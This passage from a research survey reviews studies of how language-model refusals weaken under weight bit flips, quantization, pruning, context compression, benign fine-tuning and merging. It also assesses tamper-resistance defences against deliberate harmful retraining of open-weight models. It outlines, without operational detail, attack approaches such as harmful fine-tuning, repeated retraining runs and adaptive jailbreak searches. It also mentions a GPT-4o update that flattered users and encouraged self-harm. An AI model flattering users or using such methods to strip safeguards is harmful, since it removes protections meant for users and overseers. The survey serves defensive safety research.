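*Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a very small language model, each of which randomly flipped about 0.03% of the eligible weight bits. Most trials left the model's ability to predict text close to normal, but 26 ruined it. In some cases, a single one of the flipped bits was enough to cause the collapse, so someone who could choose which bit to flip could cause it deliberately.

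To find rare faults that weaken refusal, researchers would have to test each fault on a list of harmful requests. Rubey and colleagues drew a new fault for each run, which works well for estimating the average effect but gives only one observation of each fault. Researchers would also have to test many faults. If 3,000 random faults all left refusals intact, a developer could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such faults would weaken them.

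A rate of one in 1,000 could still matter in a large service. A corrupted weight stays corrupted until the system reloads the model, so one bad fault would affect every conversation on that copy of the model until then. A company running 1,000 copies might have 999 that refuse normally and one that doesn't, with almost no change in its overall refusal rate.

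## Refusals before and after compression and ordinary fine-tuning

A hardware fault typically damages a few weights among billions. Compressing a model to 4 bits per weight changes nearly all of them, and developers do this to make the model cheaper to run. They also delete weights, shorten the model's input, fine-tune it for a customer's work or blend it with another model. They don't intend these changes to weaken refusals, and many check only that the changed model still performs its intended task well. Researchers have also tested refusals by giving a model the same harmful requests before and after the change.

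### Rounding the weights

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value from a short list. With 4 bits, the list has sixteen values. Suppose a group of weights runs from −0.75 to 0.75. Sixteen evenly spaced values are then 0.1 apart, and a weight $w$ becomes

$$\hat{w} = -0.75 + 0.1 \times \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w + 0.75}{0.1}\right).$$

A weight of 0.32 becomes 0.35, and a weight of 0.28 becomes 0.25. No weight changes by more than 0.05. But if the largest weight in the group were 3.0, the sixteen values would be 0.25 apart, and errors could reach 0.125. Software therefore usually divides the weights into small groups, often of 32 or 64, and gives each group its own list of values.

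Two popular methods, AWQ and GPTQ, also run sample text through the model to see which errors would do the most damage. AWQ protects the weights that matter most for that text. GPTQ rounds the weights in stages, adjusting those that remain to make up for the errors from rounding. Many people who run models on their own computers use GGUF, a family of formats that ranges from about 8 bits per weight (Q8_0) down to between 2 and 3 (Q2_K).

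### Nine copies that kept their quality and lost refusals

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether a compressed model that still writes well can skip safety testing. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. Kadadekar measured quality with three scores, one each for closeness in meaning to a reference answer (BERTScore), shared wording, and coherence. He called a compressed model a "hidden danger" if its quality dropped by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate dropped by at least 10 points.

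Nine copies met that definition, and a tenth copy (the last row of the table) just missed it on quality. All changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
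| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

A developer who looked only at quality could have approved all nine. Interpreting the quality scores differently would not have made them a reliable guide to safety. Kadadekar paired quality measures with safety measures in 36 ways, and in every pairing the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others.

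Seven of the nine came from the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. The milder GGUF formats, from Q8_0 down to the nominally 4-bit Q4_K_M, did much better. An AI judge found no change in refusal larger than 2.7 points in these formats, although Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M copies after further checks.

The smaller falls in the table are less certain than the large ones. The table's refusal figures don't match the judge's and may come from phrase matching. By the judge's count, the largest change in any Q3_K_S copy was 8.2 points, so the Llama copy listed at −13.6 would not have reached the threshold. This seems to conflict with Kadadekar's report that relabelling by a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, changed none of the ten classifications. The falls of more than 50 points are better supported, because the judge's labels also show changes of up to 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ.

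### Internal checks that gave the wrong answer

Kadadekar also compared the refusal direction in each AWQ and GPTQ copy with the original model's. The cosine similarity was above 0.97 in every copy, even those where refusal had collapsed, so checking only that the direction was intact would not have revealed the collapse.

The cosine shows whether the refusal direction has moved, but not how far an activation extends along it. Suppose a harmful request used to push the activation 5 units along that direction and now pushes it only 1. The cosine is still 1 because the direction hasn't moved, but the push may be too weak to produce a refusal. Kadadekar suggests measuring this strength in future work. In another check, neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was a general pattern and didn't identify which copies were dangerous.

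*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite mismatch. It estimated which words a model was preparing to produce just before it answered, and combined two scores into a safety margin: how well words about danger separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and how strongly words of compliance were associated with the harmful ones. When three Qwen3 models were compressed to 4 bits, the margin shrank, but their refusal rates rose slightly, from 38.3% to 40.3% in the smallest and from 75.4% to 78.9% in the largest. Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate went from 95.8% to 96.2%. On this evidence, an internal check can indicate a problem in a model that refuses as often as before, though the smaller margin might matter for requests outside the test.

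Kadadekar's alternative is a screening index based on how a model words its refusals. Dangerous copies tended to lose their stock openings and ramble more. The index flagged all ten copies in the table for further testing and rated 23 of the 45 compressed copies low-risk. But Kadadekar chose its features and cut-offs using those same copies. Refitting the index with one copy left out at a time gave the same result, but this is only a partial safeguard because the features and cut-offs stayed fixed. The variety of openings alone flagged nine of the ten. The index also needs a sample of the model's refusals, and a developer who has collected responses to harmful requests to get that sample can count the refusals directly.

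### Why tests of 4-bit models disagree

Other tests of 4-bit models found much smaller effects. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights. At 4 bits, refusals fell by 4.7 points on average, as counted by an improved phrase list, though one model's fell by 18.5. After the researchers used human labels to correct for the list's errors, the average fall was 3.6 points, and harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points. Their original list had made more errors, partly because it didn't include the curly apostrophe that one family of models used in its refusals.

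Llama 3.2 1B, which appears in both studies, lost more than 60 points in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies and 0.4 points in the copy that Abbas and colleagues made with a different 4-bit method. The difference in method may explain the gap, but Kadadekar's copies also scored about 8 points higher on quality than the original, which is odd for a compressed model. Something besides the rounding may have differed too, such as how the software presented the requests.

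*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) offers the best explanation so far of why results vary. The study compared three models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their compressed copies and found two clear shifts, in opposite directions. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak requests, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Qwen2.5-3B got worse, but only in a test that supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, where it went on to give harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Human labels suggested a larger rise.

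Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, first by shuffling the rounding errors among the weights and then by replacing them with random noise of equal size. Individual trials shifted the models' compliance rates by up to several points in either direction, but the average shift was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the shifts. Applying only half of each real error made Llama comply 5.8 points less often, although its predictions of ordinary text barely changed. The effect therefore depends on which weights change and in which direction. Both vary with the software used, and llama.cpp's Q4_K_M shifted neither model's compliance rate.

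Two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently, so a safety test of one doesn't cover the other.

Compression also changes many individual answers without changing the overall refusal rate. Even 8-bit copies, whose overall rates did not clearly change, changed the judged outcome on 3% to 10% of Kaya's requests. A study that counts only lost refusals will therefore find damage even when the overall rate is unchanged. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 harmful requests and reported how many refusals disappeared after compression and how many outcomes changed in total. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives the number of refusals gained, assuming both are shares of the same 100 requests.

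| Model | Lost at 4 bits | Gained at 4 bits | Lost after deleting 20% of weights | Gained after deleting 20% of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 5 | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

The 4-bit models together lost 34 refusals and gained 46, although the study concludes that compression systematically degrades safety. These counts come from a phrase list that matched any answer containing a word such as "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal, so some of the changes in both directions are probably errors.

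### Deleting weights

Pruning sets some weights to zero. The simplest method deletes the smallest. A widely used alternative called Wanda scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert.$$

Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input. A weight of 0.1 with a typical input of 20 scores 2, while a weight of 0.5 with a typical input of 1 scores 0.5. Wanda would delete the larger weight first because it contributes less to the output. If the sample text contains few harmful requests, weights used mainly for refusing may score low and be deleted.

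The pruned models in the table lost 44 refusals and gained 40, which is no clear decline. Heavier pruning may reduce refusals. Elluru and colleagues report that pruning caused a sharp drop in genuine refusals in models that accept images. They also compared the effects of 4-bit rounding and of deleting half the weights on the image-processing parts of two models. Pruning kept more of the original pathways than rounding did, but it rotated or weakened the features they carried, while the features that survived rounding were better aligned. This suggests that a map of which components matter could look reassuring after pruning even though the signals had changed. However, the comparison used questions about colours and sizes, not refusals.

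Quality scores are a poor guide here too, judging from a related behaviour. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) tested whether models would hold back, much as they do when refusing, by answering "unknown" to questions about people when the text did not contain enough information to answer. After pruning with Wanda removed half of Mistral 7B's weights, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) rose by only 3.5%, but the share of answers that relied on a stereotype rose from 28% to 52%. The same treatment raised Gemma 2 9B's perplexity by 46.5% but left its share of stereotyped answers unchanged.

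Rounding produced a milder version of the same problem. In Rath and Maliakkal's *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), 4-bit copies of three models gave at least one stereotyped answer on 2–6% of the questions where the original models never had. For 3-bit copies, the range was 6–21%.

### Compressing the request instead of the model

Long inputs take a lot of compute to process, so some systems use a separate encoder to compress a text into a short series of vectors, which the model takes as input instead of the words. Developers train these encoders to preserve meaning, usually by checking whether the original text can be reconstructed from the vectors.

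Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, used two kinds of encoder. ICAE produces a fixed number of vectors, while ARC produces a number that depends on the length of the text. The table gives refusal rates for 156 harmful requests.

| Model | Encoder | Plain text | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC | 96.15% | 36.54% |
| Llama-2-7B | ICAE | 97.44% | 85.9% |
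| Mistral-7B v0.2 | ICAE | 62.82% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | ARC | 20.51% | 8.97% |

Llama-3.1's refusal rate fell less steeply on two public test sets, from 84% to 47.5% on one and from 93% to 70% on the other. None of these models' weights had been changed. Nguyen and Lin examined the internals of two of the models and found that compressed harmful requests no longer pushed activations towards refusal, though the models could still interpret them well enough to answer.

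Systems of this kind normally compress a long document and leave the user's question as text. Nguyen and Lin compressed the whole request, so the model never received the harmful words as text. They wanted to test whether preserving a request's meaning is enough to preserve refusal, and evidently it isn't. The result doesn't show that compressing a background document weakens refusals of a request left as text, and it doesn't cover agents that lose an instruction when software shortens their history.

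Nguyen and Lin could largely undo the damage. They encoded each training request twice, once as it was and once with a note that it violated safety guidelines, and averaged the difference, $\Delta$. They then changed each compressed vector $m_k$ to

$$m_k' = m_k + \alpha\, p_k\, \Delta_k,$$

where $p_k$ is a small classifier's estimate that the vector carries unsafe intent and $\alpha$ sets the strength. At the highest strength, refusals in Mistral v0.2 rose from 16.5% to 57.5% on one public set, exactly its rate with plain text, and from 20% to 81% on the other, well above its plain-text rate of 63%. Llama-2 also recovered. The classifier kept refusals of harmless requests near zero.

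The repair shows that the models can still refuse when something prompts them to. But the new classifier helps recognize harm, so the system has another safeguard that can fail. Nguyen and Lin did not try the repair on Llama-3.1, which had lost the most, because the method needs a fixed number of vectors.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Companies often fine-tune a model on their own examples, and this can weaken refusals even when every example is harmless. In the largest recent test, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points, their threshold for weakened refusal, in 84 versions. The table covers the 120 versions (15 per model) in which they trained only a small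 set of added weights.

| Model | Versions weakened | Compliance before | Compliance after, weakened versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 of 15 | 0.7% | 34–59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 of 15 | 3.1% | 23–34% |
| Ministral-8B | 9 of 15 | 24.3% | 46–92% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4 of 15 | 7.3% | 18–24% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 10 of 15 | 1.0% | 12–48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 of 15 | 1.4% | 13–36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 of 15 | 2.1% | 13–22% |
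| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 9 of 15 | 0.7% | 11–22% |

These losses are far larger than most of those from 4-bit rounding. For the other 18 versions, Cao and colleagues retrained all the weights of two models, and compliance reached 41% to 84%.

Fine-tuning on general instructions paired with helpful answers weakened refusals the most, while school mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly left them intact. OLMo-2 was an exception, since training on mathematics raised its compliance by 23 to 35 points. General instruction data may have a larger effect because it teaches a model to start helping straight away, whatever the request. Runs that differed only in their random starting point ended up as much as 26 points apart, so a company can't assume that a repeat of a safe training run will also be safe.

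*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on the same mathematics problems (GSM8K) substantially reduced the safety of Llama-3.1-8B. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, that model's compliance stayed below 1.5% after training on either mathematics or medicine. Differences in the length or strength of the training might explain the discrepancy, which is a reason not to treat any type of data as safe in itself.

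Cao and colleagues also investigated whether the weakened models had stopped recognizing harm. They trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the original model's activations, and applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. They measured how far apart the two kinds of request were with

$$d' = \frac{\text{mean harmful score} - \text{mean harmless score}}{\text{typical spread of the scores}}.$$

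At the end of the user's request, $d'$ was about the same as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the weakened versions kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the versions that still refused. The harmful requests that a model answered had drifted furthest towards the harmless side. The models still carried the information that a request was harmful, but less of it reached the point where the answer begins. A probe can't show that the model uses this information, and Cao and colleagues don't claim that the drift causes the compliance.

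The finding suggests that a filter that reads the model's activations at the end of the request might keep working after fine-tuning has eroded the refusals, so it could serve as a more independent backup. But the probes were nearly perfect partly because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from new sources, the probe at that position flagged only 27% to 51% of the harmful ones, even in the original models, so it would need better training before anyone relied on it.

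Within each model, the separation just before the answer closely tracked the loss of refusal, so it is a more promising internal check than Kadadekar's cosine. This check may not work for compression, because Kaya found that rounding moved activations along the refusal direction even in copies whose behaviour had not changed.

Some training methods try to protect refusal during fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* preserves the internal geometry that refusals depend on, and reports much smaller safety losses than ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, with competitive mathematics scores. According to Cao and colleagues, Du and colleagues (2025) found that the refusal direction drifts during harmless instruction training, and kept activations from shifting along that direction. These methods protect a known mechanism, so they may work less well where refusal depends on something else.

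### Merging models

Merging gives a model a new skill without further training. Engineers take a version that somebody has already fine-tuned for the skill, subtract the original weights to get a *task vector*, and add a fraction of it to the model they want to improve:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{skilled}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

If a weight is 0.30 in the original and 0.36 in a version trained on mathematics, merging with $\lambda = 0.5$ sets it to 0.33.

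In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merged models from three originals and included a harmless mathematics skill in half of the merged models. On a fixed list of harmful requests, adding mathematics lowered attack success from 20% to as low as 9% in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 17% to as low as 7% in Llama-3.1-8B. The judges' errors on copyrighted text explain most of these drops, so refusals probably stayed about the same. In Mistral-7B, attack success rose from 48% to over 50%.

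The merged Qwen and Llama models looked equally safe on that list, but an automated attack that adapts to the model succeeded on 28% to 38% of requests to the merged Qwen models and at most 12% of those to the merged Llama models. The attack succeeded on 48% of requests to the unmerged Qwen, so merging had not created the weakness. A before-and-after comparison on plain requests can show that a change did no damage but miss weaknesses the model already had.

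Merging models can also preserve refusal while destroying another ability. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to refuse jailbreaks and another to grade how harmful medical requests were. The merged models refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks, close to the refusal specialist's 88%, but their grading accuracy fell from 77% to at most 13%. The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, so they didn't oppose each other. Refusal survived largely because its vector was four to five times larger in each layer. When the researchers retrained the refusal specialist on less data, which shrank its largest changes, the merged models refused only 29% to 69% of jailbreaks.

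A merge can also move a model back towards its base version from before safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) did this with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and their scores on a test of toxic text fell to about the level of the base models. Merging can also reverse safety losses from fine-tuning. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that do this by merging selected weights back in.

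## Stress tests against deliberate retraining

Companies that merge models or fine-tune them on their own records usually want to keep the refusals, but other people fine-tune models on harmful examples to remove them. This quickly undoes ordinary refusal training. Researchers have developed defences that add training before release, meant to make refusals harder to remove. Several of these defences looked strong in their inventors' tests, but most looked much weaker once other researchers attacked them in more ways or for longer.

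### The developer moves first

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company could do this because the model ran on its own servers. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses the two cases to show why an open release is hard to correct.

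The developer of an open-weight model chooses its defences once, before release. Anyone who downloads the model can study those defences, choose an attack to match, train for as long as they like, and start again from the original file if the attack fails. The developer can't solve this by training longer, because the attacker decides how much training to do afterwards.

### Two curves

*Tamper resistance* is how well a safeguard holds as somebody puts more and more effort into changing the model. Describing it takes two curves: harmfulness $H(b)$ after an amount of effort $b$, and capability $C(b)$, which is how well the model still does ordinary tasks. The attacker needs both to be high, since a model that no longer refuses but can't write a coherent paragraph is of little use. The cost of a successful attack is therefore the smallest effort that achieves both:

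$$b^* = \min\{\,b : H(b) \ge h \ \text{ and } \ C(b) \ge c\,\},$$

where $h$ and $c$ are the levels the attacker needs.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) argue in *TamperTest* for testing a model at regular intervals throughout an attack, using an example similar to this one. Suppose one model resists 400 steps of harmful training before it gives way, and another resists only 50, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Stopping the test at 300 steps would make the first model look secure, while testing only at step 500 would show no difference between the two.

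They also combine the two curves into one number, the area under safety multiplied by capability:

$$\mathrm{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{safety}(t) \times \text{capability}(t)\, dt.$$

These stress tests measured hazardous biological knowledge, not refusals. A Llama 3 8B model with a defence called LAT scored 0.321, barely more than an undefended Llama 3.1 8B (0.316). Another defence, TAR, scored only about 0.15 because the model had lost most of its general ability. The score alone can therefore mislead, because it falls whenever capability falls. A model that is already poor at release is less useful to honest users. Some defences instead aim to make the model lose capability only under attack, so that the loss affects the attacker.

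### Two early defences

RepNoise and TAR were both introduced in 2024. RepNoise trains a model until its activations on harmful material resemble random noise, which should leave later training with nothing useful to build on. RepNoise's developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran each of those tests five times with the same model and code but shuffled the training examples. The original code always presented them in the same order, so repeating a test could only give the same result. At two of the three training speeds, the most damaging run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama 2 after the same attack.

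An attacker can retrain a model several times and keep the run that worked best, so a defence's average success rate over five runs can greatly overstate the protection it gives. If the defence holds in four runs out of five, its success rate is 80%, but the attacker needs only five tries on average instead of one, and the chance that at least one of five tries works is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%.

RepNoise had not removed the harmful information either. Fine-tuning on a small set of harmless examples restored much of the model's ability to answer harmful questions.

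*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, a method that simulates the attack during training. TAR repeatedly fine-tunes the model on harmful examples, measures how likely the damaged version still is to refuse, and adjusts the original weights so that later damaged versions are more likely to refuse.

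The originally reported benefit for refusals was modest. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded on the defended model 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary Llama 3 8B. The defended model also scored lower for conversation, at 6.3 out of 10 compared with 8.1.

Qi and colleagues tested only TAR's stronger claims, which were about hazardous knowledge. The first version of the TAR paper reported resistance to up to 5,000 steps of training. Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks that had reportedly failed or only partly worked. In all three, the best of five runs raised the model's accuracy on biosecurity questions above 60%, compared with 25% for guessing and about 70% for the original Llama. Tamirisa and colleagues then found that a fault in the software they had used had let the test attacks reuse data orderings from the model's training. Their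 revised paper reports consistent resistance for 500 steps and variable results by 1,000.

Averaging results across attacks had also made TAR look stronger. Two of its 28 test attacks used a different form of fine-tuning and removed most of its protection. If 26 attacks left a model's accuracy at 25%, the level of random guessing, and two restored it to 65%, the average would still be only 28%.

Qi and colleagues found that the TAR model they tested, which its developers had built to withhold biological knowledge, answered some harmful requests that the original Llama refused. The added safeguard had apparently weakened the model's refusals.

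### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench to avoid relying on a few fixed attacks. They took 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights and tried nine kinds of tampering on each: six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, two of harmless fine-tuning, and one that altered the model's internal activity while it ran. For each pairing of model and attack, they used an automated search to try 40 variations, then kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth.

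Every model ended with a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning differed fairly little, averaging between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models.

When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit on lost capability and searched for harmfulness alone, the resulting version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. The limit therefore matters, but it is slightly loose. With the 560 questions used in the test, a model that scores 45% has a margin of error of about 4 points, nearly as much as the loss the limit allowed.

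Only some of the 21 scores are evidence of lost refusals. Some of the models are base models, which have had little training to refuse, so their scores mainly show that fine-tuning can teach a model to help with harmful requests. Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before anyone tampered with it. The scores for the chat versions of Llama are better evidence because their developer had given them substantial safety training.

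Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences, including one whose developers had trained it to withstand the removal of its refusal direction. The table compares two of the five with the undefended model.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro before tampering | Worst StrongREJECT score after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 45% | 0.88 |
| CRL | 45% | 0.87 |
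| TAR | 18% | 0.76 |

CRL trains the model to keep its activations for harmful and harmless material apart. After harmless fine-tuning, average harmfulness was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it, but CRL made almost no difference against deliberate attacks. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score, but the model had lost more than half its MMLU-Pro score before any attack. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

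Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. Four (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level in the two models for which the study reports that comparison. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, yet harmfulness after deliberate attacks averaged at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 in one model and had no effect in the other two.

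In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer than smaller ones. Under one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a StrongREJECT score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Under another kind, the two Qwen models scored almost the same, at 0.88 and 0.89. The larger models may have scored higher because StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, which a more capable model can write more easily once it stops refusing.

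### What fifteen defences assume about the attacker

TamperBench shows that the defences fail but gives less information about why. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) compared the designs of fifteen defences and sorted them by what they are meant to deny the attacker. The twelve they call *anchoring* defences are designed to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The three they call *self-destruction* defences let the model learn it but are designed to make that learning ruin the model's general ability.

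The study also reduces the fifteen to four mathematical templates. Training lowers a *loss*, a measure of the model's errors. In the templates, $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L_{\text{align}}$ for the loss on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, $L_{\text{harm}}$ for the loss on harmful answers (low when the model produces them easily), and $L_{\text{cap}}$ for the loss on ordinary tasks. Any other Greek letter in front of a term sets how much that term counts.

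The first template prepares for small disturbances:

$$\lambda L_{\text{cap}}(\theta) + \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta).$$

The developer looks for the disturbance $\delta$, within a permitted set $\Delta$, that most damages the model's behaviour, and trains the model to behave well despite it. Vaccine disturbs the activations and VAA disturbs the weights. However, this training covers only disturbances within $\Delta$. If the defence covers changes of up to 1 unit and each step of an attack moves the weights 0.01 units in the same direction, the attack leaves the protected region after 100 steps.

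The second template tries to remove the material that harmful training would use:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta) - \beta L_{\text{harm}}(\theta).$$

The minus sign rewards the model for being bad at harmful answers, and $R_{\text{purge}}$ penalises useful structure in its activations on harmful text. RepNoise, which works this way, can scramble only the structure that exists when the developer trains the defence. Later training can build new structure or recover what the scrambling missed.

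The third template rehearses an attack:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta).$$

Here $\theta'$ is the model after a short simulated attack, and $R$ penalises traits the developer doesn't want the attacked model to have. TAR penalises a preference for harmful answers and CTRAP penalises remaining usefulness, so the same formula can serve either strategy. The simulated attack has to be short because the developer must repeat it throughout training, whereas a real attack can last much longer.

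The fourth template ties harmful learning to general damage:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta).$$

In a defence called SEAM, the coupling term acts on *gradients*, the directions in which each loss rises fastest. A small step of size $\eta$ that lowers the harmful loss changes the capability loss by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{cap}} \approx -\eta\, (g_h \cdot g_c),$$

where $g_h$ and $g_c$ are the gradients of the harmful loss and the capability loss. If the developer has trained the two to point in opposite directions, their product is negative, so capability loss rises as harmful loss falls. But gradients change as the weights move, and nothing keeps them opposed after release.

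SDD trains the model to meet harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. For example, the model might respond to a question about making a bomb by explaining how to water a fern. Harmful fine-tuning has to undo this training, and undoing it is supposed to damage the model's general ability to follow instructions. The model's irrelevant answers are harmless but aren't refusals, so counting refusals would understate its safety.

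The sorting is not fully consistent. For example, the study's table puts a defence called AntiDote under the first template, while the text describes it under the third. The general argument is that each template is designed for a limited attacker, and a real attacker can exceed the limit. This is persuasive, but it would apply to almost any defence a developer finalises before release, and it doesn't show how soon a particular defence will fail.

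### Seventy-two longer attacks

Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the fifteen defences to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They put each defended model through the same harmful fine-tuning at three speeds, making 72 runs, and did the same to the undefended models. They measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points in each run.

Harmfulness was higher after retraining than at release in all 72 runs. The average rise was 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale, and individual rises ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. Because a rise as small as 0.022 hardly matters in practice, the comparison with undefended models is more informative than the count of 72. At the fastest speed, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

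Capability did not always survive. The table shows four runs at the fastest speed, with capability as average accuracy on four tests.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr-7B | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3-8B | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr-7B | 0.069 or less | 0.425 | 0.378 |

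The attack on Vaccine was a complete success, since the model became more harmful and also better at ordinary tasks. CTRAP is meant to make a model self-destruct when attacked, but the model lost only about an eighth of its accuracy. VAA was designed to block harmful learning, but in Qwen3 it worked more like a self-destruction defence, as the attacked model did little better than guessing on four-choice questions.

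VAA on Zephyr-7B is the one clear exception. Its harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any of the three speeds. But the defence lowered the model's capability score at release to 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. The study also ran each attack only once, with one set of harmful examples. RepNoise looked just as strong before Qi and colleagues repeated its tests, and TamperBench did not include VAA, so nobody in these studies has tried a range of attacks on it. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that a longer attack might break it.

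None of the six tested defences came from the second template, so the evidence for that group is the earlier failure of RepNoise. Booster and SDD appear in both this study and TamperBench, and neither did much to stop a determined attacker in either one. The two teams chose their attacks differently, so a quirk of one test is unlikely to explain the result.

### What a delay is worth

Defenders can reply that any defence can be broken, and that one which makes an attack slower or more expensive is still useful. Tamirisa and colleagues write that tamper resistance raises an attacker's initial costs but that people can eventually get round it. Qi and colleagues accept that defences may raise costs in some cases. They compare an honest claim about a defence to the rating on a safe, which may certify that the safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

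TamperBench offers some evidence that defences against retraining might help a company whose training data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, even if they don't stop anyone who means to remove the refusals. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences, Booster and TAR, to resist a much weaker attack than their full-strength one, with little training and few harmful examples. Booster lowered harmfulness after the weaker attack from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 in the base version of Llama-3-8B. TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full-strength attack, every version scored at least 0.82.

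A rating like the one for safes would need the cost of a successful attack on the defended model, compared with its undefended twin:

$$\text{delay factor} = \frac{b^*_{\text{defended}}}{b^*_{\text{undefended}}}.$$

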